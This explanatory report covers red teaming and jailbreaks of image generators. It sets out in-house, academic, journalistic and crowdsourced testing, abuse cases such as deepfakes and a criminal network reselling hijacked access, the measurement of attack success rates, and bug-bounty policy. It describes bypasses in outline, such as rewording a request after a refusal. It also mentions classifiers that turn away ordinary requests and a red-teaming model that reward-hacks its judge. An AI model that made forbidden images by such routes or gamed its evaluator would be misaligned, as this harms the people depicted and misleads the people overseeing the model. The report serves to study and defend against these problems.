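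A company can restrict a whole class of photographs when a mistake would be especially serious. When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o generator, it blocked edits to realistic pictures of children and set its classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test of almost 4,000 pictures, the classifier found 97% of the realistic pictures of children, but one in five of the pictures it labelled that way showed something else. It correctly labelled only 77.6% of the realistic pictures of adults. If a company that makes birthday invitations used the same rule, it would turn away most parents who wanted to add a party hat to a child's photograph, as well as some adults editing pictures of themselves.

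### An open-ended request lets the model supply the content

The parent who asked for a birthday cake and got a clown had left much of the scene for the model to fill in. Models learn some violent and sexual patterns from their training pictures, so open-ended requests can produce violent or sexual images. People can also leave details out deliberately to get such images. Mindgard got sexual and violent pictures from Grok with a prompt that never explicitly asked for them, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

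An early study, *ART* (2024), examined accidental failures, in which prompts that seem harmless produce unsafe pictures. Its researchers collected prompts and pictures that users had posted on Lexica, an online gallery. They kept a prompt only if none of three text detectors flagged it and at least one of three image detectors flagged its picture. About 15,600 prompts met both conditions.

The study doesn't show how often this happens to ordinary users. The researchers searched the gallery for 81 words connected with harmful subjects, so the prompts were not a random sample, and one image detector's mistake was enough to include a harmless picture. *ART* also reports success rates of 56% to 63% on three open models, but those come from prompts that a language model rewrote repeatedly to make harmful pictures more likely. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image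 Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the *ART* method succeeded on a newer open model in 45%, 34% or 1.6% of cases, depending on the automated judge.

A blocklist is particularly unsuitable here because ordinary requests use the same words as these prompts. The system therefore has to rely mostly on the output classifier. Each time the classifier blocks a picture, a user who asked for nothing forbidden gets a refusal, though trying again may help.

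A generator can rewrite an unsafe request instead of refusing it. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that Nano Banana Pro tends to make prompts safer by rewriting them, while Seedream 4.5, a generator from ByteDance, either blocks a request or lets it through. On a set of test prompts, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. The two models differ in many other respects, so the gap may not come from the rewriting. When Cheng and colleagues used rewriting to reduce wrongful refusals, it often changed the meaning of the prompt, so a user could receive a picture that wasn't what they asked for, which refusal rates don't capture.

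*SafeEditor* (2025) describes another method, in which a model edits unsafe pictures into safe ones after generation instead of withholding them. For the parent, it could remove the clown and leave the cake. The edited pictures matched their prompts less closely, though a second round of editing could partly compensate by making them more attractive. After further rounds, the model became overcautious and picture quality fell.

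## Who finds the weaknesses, and how?

Employees, hired experts, researchers, reporters, hobbyists and criminals all find weaknesses in image generators' safeguards. What they can find depends largely on their access. A tester inside the company can switch off the filters, look at pictures that users never receive and work out which check failed. A person with an ordinary account gets a picture or a refusal and usually doesn't learn which check was responsible.

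### In-house testers and hired experts

A developer's own testers look for anything that breaks its rules and report what they find within the company. OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 counted the forbidden pictures that each layer of filters would have caught, which only someone with inside access could have done. In-house testers can also repeat a test as often as they need. The generator's thinking mode made so few forbidden pictures from the first 3,112 prompts that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to get enough to measure the filters. OpenAI also assembled 772 risky pictures to test its biology check.

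Developers also hire outside experts before release, usually to look for harms that take specialist knowledge to recognize. For example, a bioweapons expert assessed infographics from Images 2.0. These experts report all their findings to the developer, which decides what to publish.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises from the early 2020s. Experts generally had more time, and in two cases the testing lasted six to seven months before release. Experts also sometimes received a version of the model without guardrails. Members of the public who took part through crowdwork websites or live events had 30 to 50 minutes per task and could use the model only through an API. All six exercises tested language models, so they are better evidence of how companies organise testing than of how image generators fail.

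Neither internal nor external testers have much power over a release. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team, because of its conflicting interests, may never recommend blocking a release, while an external team might recommend it but usually can't enforce it.

### Academics, security firms and journalists

Academics usually test commercial products through the same website or API as paying customers. They look for types of failure that affect several products and publish the results, so a developer may first hear of a weakness when the paper appears. They can learn more about open models, which they can run and inspect on their own computers. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) mention in *Adversarial Nibbler* that earlier researchers reverse-engineered the safety filter of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that it blocked sexual pictures but not violence or gore. Nobody outside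 OpenAI could do the same with DALL·E 3, so Villa and colleagues had to time its refusals instead.

Security firms have similar access but a different motive. Mindgard, the British company that got forbidden pictures from ChatGPT and Grok in 2026, sells AI security, so exposing a striking failure in a famous product also advertises its services. Such firms therefore have reason to search hard and publicise what they find. They may also tell the developer. Mindgard reported the ChatGPT problem to OpenAI in May, but Malwarebytes wrote that OpenAI had apparently not replied by 22 June. OpenAI announced new safeguards after the BBC contacted it, according to the BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished.

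These reports can be hard for outsiders to check. When Mindgard told Axios in July that the same technique worked on Grok, the reporters tried the prompt and Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed, and supplied a video of the technique working. Both accounts can be true because outputs vary by chance. A video proves that a failure happened but gives little indication of how many attempts it took. Mindgard's founder also predicted that more testing would turn up much worse pictures, but the evidence given to Axios could not establish this.

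Journalists tend to run a few tests on a subject already in the news. The Guardian tested four chatbots after a French member of parliament posted an altered photograph of a Muslim woman without her hijab, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). The reporters used an AI-generated picture, so they did not alter a picture of a real person. ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab on request. Gemini first refused, saying it could not alter someone's appearance without their consent, but complied when the reporters described the change differently. Only Gemini's response is clear evidence of a bypassed guardrail. The other two may have had no guardrail against the edit, or no rule against it.

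Reporters normally ask companies for comment, so developers usually hear of these findings before publication. But the request goes to a press office and may arrive only shortly before the article appears. In the Guardian's case, all the companies declined to comment.

Campaign groups also run tests, and some repeat them. The Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, tested six image generators for election disinformation in spring 2026 and again that autumn. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one company had made real safety improvements. Repeating a test is one of the few ways an outsider can check whether a published problem remains, although it can't show whether publication led to a fix.

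### Manual probing, contests and automated search

In manual probing, a person submits a request and uses the result to decide what to try next. People can notice failures that nobody thought to test for, but they are slow and tend to repeat what has already worked. Feffer and colleagues describe testers with limited time who kept probing one subject because it easily produced harmful results, leaving harder subjects unexplored.

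A crowdsourced contest recruits many people, hoping they will try different approaches. Adversarial Nibbler, run by Quaye and colleagues, asked for prompts that looked harmless but produced unsafe pictures. Its first round ran from July to October 2023. For each prompt, a participant received up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without being told which model had made each one. The participant could then submit an unsafe picture and describe the harm and any technique used.

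Five trained raters checked each submission, and the participant earned 0.2 points for each rater who judged the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. The organisers then multiplied each participant's total by a creativity score, which rewarded varied prompts over many versions of the same idea.

The contest attracted 214 people, 88 of whom submitted a total of 1,518 pairs of prompts and pictures, with about 1,240 different prompts. One participant tried about 7,161 prompts, more than half the total tried, and supplied over a third of the submissions. Quaye and colleagues analysed only a random sample of that person's work so that it would not dominate the results. The organisers estimated from website traffic that 57.5% of participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa, although one aim of the contest was to find harms that affect less represented communities.

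Participants and raters agreed about some kinds of harm far more than others:

| Type of harm | Pictures participants put in this category | Pictures at least three of five raters put in it |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 821 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 3 |
| Hate and harassment | 36 | 4 |

Participants may have been right about stereotypes despite the low figure. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds strongly affect what they consider a stereotype, and acknowledge that the raters were probably less diverse than the participants. Developers face the same difficulty when a report comes from a user whose culture their reviewers don't know well.

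The researchers also ran the submissions through proprietary safety classifiers. The text classifiers passed 69% of the prompts that the raters had not judged safe, while the image classifiers passed only 14% of the pictures not judged safe. The contest rewarded prompts that looked harmless, so text classifiers would probably do better on ordinary forbidden requests. Even so, the gap supports checking the finished picture as well as the prompt. Participants also used techniques that the organisers' categories didn't cover, including word play and references that only people from a particular culture would recognise.

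*From Seed to Harvest* (2025) reports that the contest had collected 6,105 prompts by the end of its fourth round, of which 3,748 were distinct. Sexual prompts outnumbered hateful ones by eight to one. The dataset is public, so both developers and outsiders can use it to test the developers' systems.

Automated red teaming replaces most of the human work with models. In a typical design, one model proposes a batch of requests, the image generator attempts them, and a judge model scores the pictures. The highest-scoring requests become examples for the next batch. To test its clown filter this way, a company might have the first model write 1,000 descriptions of parties and the judge pick out those that produced clowns. The first model would then write variations on them. The designer also has to reward variety, or the search may produce hundreds of versions of the same description.

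In February 2022, DeepMind introduced the method of using one language model to write test cases for another, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. The method soon became common. Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 research papers on generative AI. Of these, 42 used AI models for tasks such as writing test requests or finding errors in the results, while 20 relied on people for this work. Another 14 used an algorithm that started with one request and kept altering it until it caused a failure. The remaining 28 attacked a particular part of the system, such as its training process.

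Automated search depends on the accuracy of its judge. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 party pictures contain a clown, and the judge finds all 10 but also mistakes 2% of the others for clowns. It will flag about 30 pictures, about 20 of them wrongly. If the system uses all 30 as examples for the next batch, it will increasingly search for pictures that the judge mislabels, so people need to check a sample of the results. A judge also can't find a type of harm that it never learned to recognise, so automated search can miss failures that a diverse group of people might notice.

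Combining the methods can help with both problems. *From Seed to Harvest* selected 1,000 Nibbler prompts, 250 for each of four types of harm, as a starting point for AI-assisted red teaming. People supplied the original ideas, and the equal numbers kept sexual content from dominating the search.

A developer can run thousands of tests on its own system without interruption. An outsider who sends thousands of borderline requests from one account looks much like an abuser, so the company's monitoring system may suspend the account before the testing is finished.

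### Discovery through abuse

Ordinary users also find weaknesses and share them in online forums. Some are curious, and others want to make forbidden images. Those who want the images have little reason to tell the developer, who might fix the weakness. The developer may then learn of it only from the harm it causes.

In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X and 4chan. One post reportedly received more than 47 million views before its removal. Graphika, a disinformation research firm, traced the pictures to a 4chan community whose users set one another daily challenges. Members of a Telegram group had also discussed how to get around the filters in Microsoft's image tools, Designer and Bing Image Creator. Like Nibbler, the 4chan challenges had many people trying to get past the same filters, but nobody protected the person in the pictures or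 reported the results to the developer.

Microsoft responded by changing Designer to prevent similar abuse. One of its engineers, Shane Jones, said he had reported weaknesses in the underlying model the previous month. Microsoft's change did not cover other companies' products. In August 2025, The Verge reported that Grok Imagine had made explicit pictures and videos of Swift from an otherwise innocuous prompt, months before the wider scandal over Grok's sexualised images of real people.

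Journalists uncovered the second case by reading a Reddit forum. In December 2025, WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* described a discussion on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had over 200,000 followers, where users traded tips for getting revealing pictures of women from Gemini. One user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked for a version in a bikini, and another replied with a deepfake. Reddit removed the request and the deepfake after WIRED reported them, and banned the forum.

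Mwende (2025) reports in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* that WIRED also ran a few tests and found that basic requests in English could turn photographs of clothed women into bikini deepfakes. If a basic request is enough, the problem may be a missing or weakened guardrail rather than a jailbreak. OpenAI told WIRED that it had relaxed some restrictions on adult bodies in nonsexual situations earlier that year, but that its rules still forbade altering another person's likeness without consent. Google cited its ban on sexually explicit content, which a picture of a woman in a bikini might not break.

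Closing the forum made the instructions harder to find, but also removed a public place where developers could have learned what users were doing. Former members could still move to private groups, where developers and reporters would not easily find them.

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that allegedly turned this kind of abuse into a business. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected customers' login credentials exposed in public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They then altered what the services would do and resold access, with detailed instructions for making forbidden pictures, many of them sexual images of celebrities. The group used OpenAI's DALL·E model and relayed requests through its own servers, according to Malpedia, a reference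 site on malicious software.

Microsoft divides the network into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users who made the pictures. Users therefore didn't need to find a weakness themselves. Some providers offered different levels of service at different prices. The requests came through the accounts of legitimate customers, which undermined the account checks that companies use to identify repeat offenders.

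Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024 and obtained an order allowing it to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It left the prompts and pictures out of its court filings to avoid spreading them further.

After the seizure, some members speculated online about who the defendants were and published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members also emailed the lawyers to blame one another. Microsoft sees this reaction as evidence that legal action can disrupt and deter such groups. The emails are good evidence of disruption within this network, but they don't show whether its customers stopped making the pictures or found another seller.

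### The "security theater" criticism

Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming comes close to this when companies and governments present it as an answer to every concern about AI safety. They point to a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that mentioned red teaming eight times. The order's definition of red teaming left open who should take part, what resources they should have and how they should report the risks they found.

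All six exercises in the comparison uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. That alone is weak evidence that the exercises were for show, because a developer could have found a problem, fixed it and had good reason to release. The stronger objection is that outsiders often couldn't tell whether this had happened. Developers published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. They often left out the details of their fixes, and no standard required them to report whether the fixes had worked.

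Developers have a reason for some of this secrecy, since published examples can help attackers. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that risk, but argue that companies could safely disclose more about the exercise itself, such as its cost and the subjects testers knowingly left out. None of the six gave a complete cost, so an independent group would struggle to tell whether it could afford similar tests.

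The main reply to the criticism is that red teaming finds real failures. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Nibbler provides similar evidence for image generators. Testing can also lead to repairs, as when OpenAI wrote a new biological policy for pictures after its expert's assessment. This answers the charge that red teaming is useless, but not the complaint that nobody has to act on the results. OpenAI chose to write that policy and to publish the failure rates for Images 2.0, and it also chose the prompts and the judge used to measure those rates.

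Drawing on 26 interviews and observations at three public events, Singh and colleagues argue that public red teaming usually begins after a company has built its system, so participants can point out failures but have little influence over what the company builds. They also argue that testing prompts is only part of red teaming as practised in military and computer security, where teams examine an organisation's people and procedures as well as its technology. At an image company, such a team would test the filters and also submit a report as an ordinary user to see whether it reached anyone who could fix the problem.

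## How often do jailbreaks succeed, and how far can the published rates be trusted?

One research team reported that its jailbreak method succeeded 85.71% of the time on DALL·E 3. Another team later re-tested several such methods and got rates at or near zero. Much of the gap comes from differences in what each team counted as an attempt and in who or what decided that a picture broke the rules.

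The re-test comes from *RISE*, a study that White Circle, an AI security firm, published in September 2026. Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) labelled about 1,300 generated pictures by hand and used the labels to check the automated judges that earlier researchers had relied on. They then re-ran earlier jailbreak methods and tested a new one of their own. White Circle sells stress tests for AI systems and filters that block the problems the tests find, so it profits if customers believe that existing guardrails are inadequate.

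### What the rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed. Testers can count each picture, each prompt or a whole run of prompts as one attempt. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts to the party-invitation product and gets three pictures for each. Twelve of the 300 pictures, from nine different prompts, contain a clown. The ASR is 4% per picture, 9% per prompt and 100% if the whole run counts as one attempt.

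The share of prompts that succeed at least once also rises with the number of pictures generated per prompt. If every picture has the same independent chance *p* of breaking the rules, at least one of *k* pictures will do so with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 4%, that is 11.5% for three pictures, 33.5% for ten and 70.6% for thirty, all for the same generator. In practice a prompt that works once is more likely to work again, so successes cluster in fewer prompts than the formula predicts.

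Kharlapenko and colleagues made three image requests per prompt. An automated judge gave each picture a score from 0 to 1, and a prompt counted as successful if its highest-scoring picture reached a threshold *t*:

ASR at *t* = (prompts whose highest score is at least *t*) ÷ (prompts tested)

For their main results, they counted only prompts that had produced a picture a person confirmed as an explicit violation.

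### How the judge changes the result

A judge's precision is the share of the pictures it flags that break the rules. Its recall is the share of rule-breaking pictures it flags. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured both against human labels of "no or weak violation", "borderline" or "explicit violation". Only pictures labelled "explicit violation" counted as successes.

The table covers 189 DALL·E 3 pictures in the nudity category, 53 of which people labelled explicit. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

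| Judge | Precision | Recall | Pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, a nudity detector | 67% | 8% | about 6 |
| CLIP-NSFW, a classifier of sexual content | 25% | 11% | about 24 |
| Q16, a general detector of inappropriate pictures | 27% | 57% | about 111 |
| InternVL2, an open model that interprets pictures | 35% | 79% | about 120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with White Circle's written criteria | 67% | 70% | about 55 |

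NudeNet would have counted about a ninth of the true number of successes among these pictures, and InternVL2 more than twice the true number. InternVL2 wrongly flagged about 78 of the 136 pictures that people had not labelled explicit, so an attack that produced only pictures like those would have scored 57% without a single real success. Gemini's total is close to the human one partly by luck, because its 18 false flags nearly cancel out its 16 misses. The rates that Mustafa and colleagues published for low-effort rewordings may contain similar errors.

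The threshold matters as much as the choice of judge. In a larger set of 582 sexual-content pictures, people labelled 216 as explicit. Gemini flagged about 259 of the 582 at a threshold of 0.7, but only about 89 at 0.8. GPT-4.1, another judge, refused to score 242 of the pictures.

The human labels are uncertain. The labellers all belonged to the research team, so they had a stake in the results, and they worked without detailed rubrics or examples. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, 0.34 to 0.38 for suicide, self-injury and graphic violence, and 0.24 for hate. Other labellers could therefore reach noticeably different success rates from the same pictures, particularly for hate. White Circle also counts borderline pictures as failed jailbreaks, which makes its rates lower than they would be under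 a looser definition.

### Why the earlier rates fell

Two methods with high published rates on DALL·E 3, FGPI and RPG-RT, automate red teaming and use the results to train the language model that writes the prompts. FGPI is the source of the 85.71% figure. In *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025), Cao, Miao and colleagues reported that RPG-RT achieved at least twice the success of other methods on three commercial services. They used NudeNet to detect nudity. Kharlapenko and colleagues give RPG-RT's rate on DALL·E 3 as 31.33% and say the test used ten prompts. No whole number of prompts out of ten gives 31.33%, so the rate must count something else, such as 94 successes in 300 pictures.

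Kharlapenko and colleagues ran RPG-RT on DALL·E 3 with its published code, using 33 prompts and 30 tries for each. The attack succeeded on 17 of the 33 prompts (52%) when NudeNet judged the images. The Gemini judge flagged three violations among 990 image requests (0.3%). Comparing these percentages directly exaggerates the effect of the judge, because the first is per prompt and the second is per request. The three violations came from at most three prompts, so changing only the judge cut the per-prompt rate from 52% to at most 9%.

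Most of the pictures NudeNet flagged in the table really were explicit, but a judge that is fairly precise on an ordinary sample can be much less precise on pictures from a system trained on its verdicts. RPG-RT trains its language model to produce whatever NudeNet flags, including pictures flagged by mistake. Researchers call this reward hacking.

FGPI's code and training data were unreleased, so Kharlapenko and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description. They tested it on an open image model behind OpenAI's moderation filters, as a stand-in for DALL·E 3. With the filters at a permissive setting, the attack succeeded on 55 of 75 prompts according to the type of judge FGPI used, but on five according to the Gemini judge. At a strict setting, it succeeded on none according to the Gemini judge. These results cast doubt on the 85.71% figure but do not directly re-test it.

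Better judges helped the older methods only a little. Training RPG-RT with the Gemini judge instead of NudeNet raised its success rate on DALL·E 3 from 0.3% to 1.7% of pictures. The FGPI-style method improved from 2.9% to 8.3% on the permissive stand-in but still scored zero on the strict one. Such methods learn from their successes, which are rare on a strict system. While collecting training examples for the FGPI-style method, the researchers got 51 apparent violations from 1,444 requests at the permissive setting and three from 1,550 at the strict setting. RPG-RT can start without successes, but it mostly recombined pieces of the human-written prompts it began with, and it never succeeded when the researchers started it with simpler prompts.

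OpenAI may also have blocked prompts that once worked. Kharlapenko and colleagues re-ran three other methods, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, on older open models. The methods succeeded 92% to 100% of the time, close to the published rates, so the reproductions seem to have worked. On DALL·E 3, all three had a success rate of zero. For RPG-RT, the researchers could not obtain the original ten prompts and chose 33 others, so their re-test can't show how much of the 31.33% was judging error and how much was real successes that OpenAI later prevented. They describe all their reproductions as best-effort, since several methods depend on prompts or data that other researchers keep private.

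### What White Circle's own method achieved

RISE evolves general strategies for writing prompts, while older methods mostly reworked single prompts. On the strict stand-in, RISE succeeded 3.67% of the time, compared with 0.9% when the same search was applied to single prompts. White Circle has withheld the strategies and the successful prompts.

On commercial systems, RISE first made 2,500 image requests to search for strategies, then 1,500 using the best five. The main tests were of female nudity, which all the companies forbid and which people can label more consistently than the other subjects. The success rates are per prompt, with three requests for each prompt.

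| System | During the search, confirmed by people | Best strategies, automated judge | Best strategies, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |

The rate for GPT-Image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, applies to the default moderation setting, but API customers can choose a much more permissive one. On Leonardo.ai, another commercial image service, people confirmed successes for 40.1% of prompts during the search alone. Kharlapenko and colleagues left out Midjourney because it has no public API suitable for such tests.

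Even with human confirmation, these rates are approximate. At three requests per prompt, 1,500 requests cover about 500 prompts, so 3.27% represents about 16 successes. The underlying rate could be anywhere between about 2% and 5% from chance alone, and the real uncertainty is wider because prompts from the same strategy resemble one another. The rates may also be too low, because the researchers used the Gemini judge to pick candidates for human review, and in the labelled samples that judge missed 9% to 30% of explicit pictures from these three systems.

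For the other subjects, people usually checked only a sample of the flagged pictures. Kharlapenko and colleagues then multiplied the automated success rate by the automated judge's precision on that sample. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, the automated rate was 54.9% of prompts, but only 38% of the flagged pictures in the sample were explicit violations, so the adjusted rate was 20.9%.

| Subject | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
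|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

People reviewed all the flagged pictures for only one of these figures, the 0.9% for self-injury on DALL·E 3. The figures for hate and suicide on the two newer systems are the least reliable, because one person labelled 30 high-scoring pictures for each. The 31.0% for hate on GPT-Image-2 could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 39%, and that range doesn't account for disagreement about what counts as hateful.

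### What a rate of 3.27% means for a user

At a success rate of 3.27% per prompt, one success on GPT-Image-2 takes about 31 prompts on average, or 92 image requests, not counting the 2,500 requests used to find the strategies.

A casual user who tries a few rewordings has no such strategies and will probably fail. Even with the 3.27% success rate from the start, the user would have only a 15% chance of succeeding within five prompts.

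A persistent user who has the strategies has much better odds. The chance of at least one success is about 64% after 31 prompts and passes 90% after 70 prompts, or 210 requests, all of which software can send automatically. The user also doesn't have to finish the search to get results, since a confirmed rate of 1.52% over about 830 prompts implies about a dozen successes along the way. The main obstacle may be account monitoring, which these rates don't take into account.

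The search also needs to happen only once. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that a strategy often worked for scenes other than those used to find it, and that a different language model could use it to some extent. If somebody shares a strategy or builds it into a tool, a casual user can, until the developer blocks it, succeed as often as a persistent one. Customers of Storm-2139, the network Microsoft sued, bought access to forbidden pictures in much this way.

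None of these rates describes ordinary use, because very few users write prompts designed to defeat the filters.

### Whether newer models resist better

GPT-Image-2 did better than OpenAI's older model, DALL·E 3, on nudity (3.27% against 13.33%) but worse on graphic violence and self-injury. Kharlapenko and colleagues had to use a different language model to write the DALL·E 3 prompts on those last two subjects, because their usual one produced too few violations. This makes the comparison uneven, but the need for the change suggests that DALL·E 3 was harder to get past on these subjects. A newer generator may also draw injuries more convincingly, which would raise its rate even if its filters were just as good. The researchers did not test that explanation.

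In October 2026, Ars Technica reported on a later White Circle test that found rates of 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1. If that test counted nudity the same way, both models did worse than their predecessors. Both rates exceed even the automated judge's figures for the earlier versions, 5.06% and 15.80%, so human review alone can't explain the increase. But a more effective search could explain it, even if the guardrails were no weaker.

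OpenAI reported the opposite result from its own test, in which ChatGPT Images 2.0 displayed a forbidden picture for 2.07% of sexual prompts, compared with 1.04% for Flare. These percentages fit four and two prompts out of 193, and OpenAI did not find the difference statistically significant. The two companies also measured different things, because OpenAI gave each version the same fixed list of prompts, while RISE adapts its prompts to the system it is testing.

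Outsiders have little time to settle such disagreements before the models are withdrawn. In November 2025, OpenAI told API customers that DALL·E 3 would shut down on 12 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Notebookcheck confirmed that the shutdown went ahead and reported that DALL·E left ChatGPT on 30 August. White Circle's highest confirmed rate from its best strategies was for DALL·E 3, which was gone before the study appeared, so no independent team can repeat the test. OpenAI has also superseded GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and now directs customers of an older model to version 2.6.

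### Benchmarks with fixed prompts

Benchmarks give every system the same tasks, which makes comparisons fairer than when each team chooses its own prompts. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) contains 6,432 risky prompts in six broad categories and 14 narrower ones. Each prompt comes with an explanation of why it is risky, which the AI judge uses to determine what to look for in the picture. The paper compares eight image models, nine defences, five safety filters and five attack strategies. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower focus on jailbreaks of diffusion models.

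Both, like RISE, concern pictures made from written prompts, so their results don't show how often people can misuse a tool that edits photographs. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026) introduced a benchmark for editing, with 1,054 pictures in 15 risk categories. The pictures contain visual instructions for the edit. AI models judge the results, which makes large tests affordable but leaves the scores open to the judging errors that Kharlapenko and colleagues measured.

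Public prompts also lose their value as a test of current systems. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 2,048 prompts released by the developers of another method, DREAM, who had found them using an older open model and its filters. The Gemini judge counted 0.8% as successful on DALL·E 3. None succeeded on GPT-Image-2, although RISE's adaptive search produced confirmed violations on that system in every category tested.

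## Where can a finder report an image jailbreak, and what do developers accept?

Most large AI developers accept security reports from the public and pay for some of them. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft generally don't pay for a jailbreak that only produces a forbidden picture, and ask finders to report it through other channels. This exclusion stems from a dispute over whether such a jailbreak is a security vulnerability.

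### The dispute over vulnerabilities

Suppose two people get past safeguards in the party-invitation product. One finds a way to download other customers' guest lists, and the other gets a picture of a clown. A security team would normally treat only the first discovery as a vulnerability, because it exposes other people's data, whereas the clown appears only to the person who requested it.

Companies' published policies largely follow this distinction. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Whenever a policy mentioned unauthorised access to data through an AI system, the company accepted such reports. Companies accepted reports of jailbreaks in only three of 11 mentions, and reports of harmful output in ten of 22. These numbers are small because only 48 of the companies mentioned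 AI problems. The numbers also cover every kind of AI product, not just image generators.

Piao and colleagues describe two views, one of which is that only the outcome counts. On this view, a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model, so existing security rules are enough, and a jailbreak that leaks nothing falls outside them. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spelling checker to refuse to correct abusive text. Unlike a spelling checker, which only corrects what the user has already written, an image generator makes the forbidden picture, usually after its developer has published a rule against such pictures and built filters to enforce it.

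The other view is that AI flaws need their own rules because developers can't repair a model the way they repair ordinary code. Developers also cite this difficulty as a reason to exclude jailbreaks from bug bounties. In the July 2024 rules for its security bounty on Bugcrowd, a platform that manages such programmes, OpenAI described safety problems as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and added that solving them often takes substantial research.

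OpenAI added safeguards in response to Mindgard's report on ChatGPT, but according to Mindgard, they didn't stop every variation of the prompt.

A year after Google began paying for flaws in its generative AI products, Brown and Jaycox (2024) explained its reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*: a model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, and Google's programme rewards only the first person to report each problem. If forty people each sent in a different wording that produced a clown, Google would have to decide whether to pay one reward or forty. Paying for every wording would encourage trivial variations, but paying for only one might deny a reward to somebody who had found a separate gap.

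A company can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding in advance what counts as success. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that made GPT-5 answer all ten of the program's questions on biological and chemical safety, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. The single-prompt rule meant that OpenAI didn't have to pay for every variation.

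That programme covered text, but a similar test could work for some pictures. A company could list ten forbidden scenes involving invented adults and pay the first person whose method produced all ten. The judges would need to agree on the results, so the test would suit nudity better than hate, which White Circle's labellers often disagreed about.

Severity is another point of dispute. Brown and Jaycox argue that jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact on users hard to assess. In Piao and colleagues' study, eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for excluding AI problems, and seven said the system was behaving as expected. These arguments are reasonable for a picture of a clown that only the user sees, but much weaker for a sexual picture of a real person, who may never have used the product and can suffer harm when others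 share the picture.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as of March 2025, also excluded cases where someone used an AI product to do something potentially harmful that other tools already made possible, such as getting an answer to a harmful question when the answer was already online. That reasoning applies less well to pictures, because a fake picture of a particular person doesn't exist until somebody makes it. A skilled person could make one with ordinary editing software, but a generator lets many more people do so.

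Developers also have trouble reproducing jailbreaks because outputs vary by chance. Brown and Jaycox write that even a well-written report with a clear video was sometimes not enough.

A finder can make this easier by recording every attempt, including the failures. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports about a model's output include statistics on how often relevant prompts produce the undesirable result. The developer must still decide what rate is high enough to matter. OpenAI does reward reports of attacks in which someone else's text takes control of a user's AI agent, but it requires a success rate of at least 50%. The same threshold would exclude White Circle's best strategies, which succeeded with only 3.27% of prompts on GPT-Image-2.

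Brown and Jaycox do acknowledge that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and report that researchers had consistently asked Google to include them. For practical reasons, a bounty for individual prompts would be hard to run, but that doesn't justify giving finders a worse way to report. A company could decline to pay for jailbreaks and still acknowledge each report, give it a case number and tell the finder what happened.

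### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft accept

OpenAI has three channels a finder might consider. A finder can start with its content-report form, which is open to ordinary users as well as developers and covers output that violates OpenAI's policies. The security bounty on Bugcrowd covers weaknesses in OpenAI's products and infrastructure. Under the bounty's 2024 rules, OpenAI excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had a further security impact that OpenAI could verify directly, and sent finders to a separate form.

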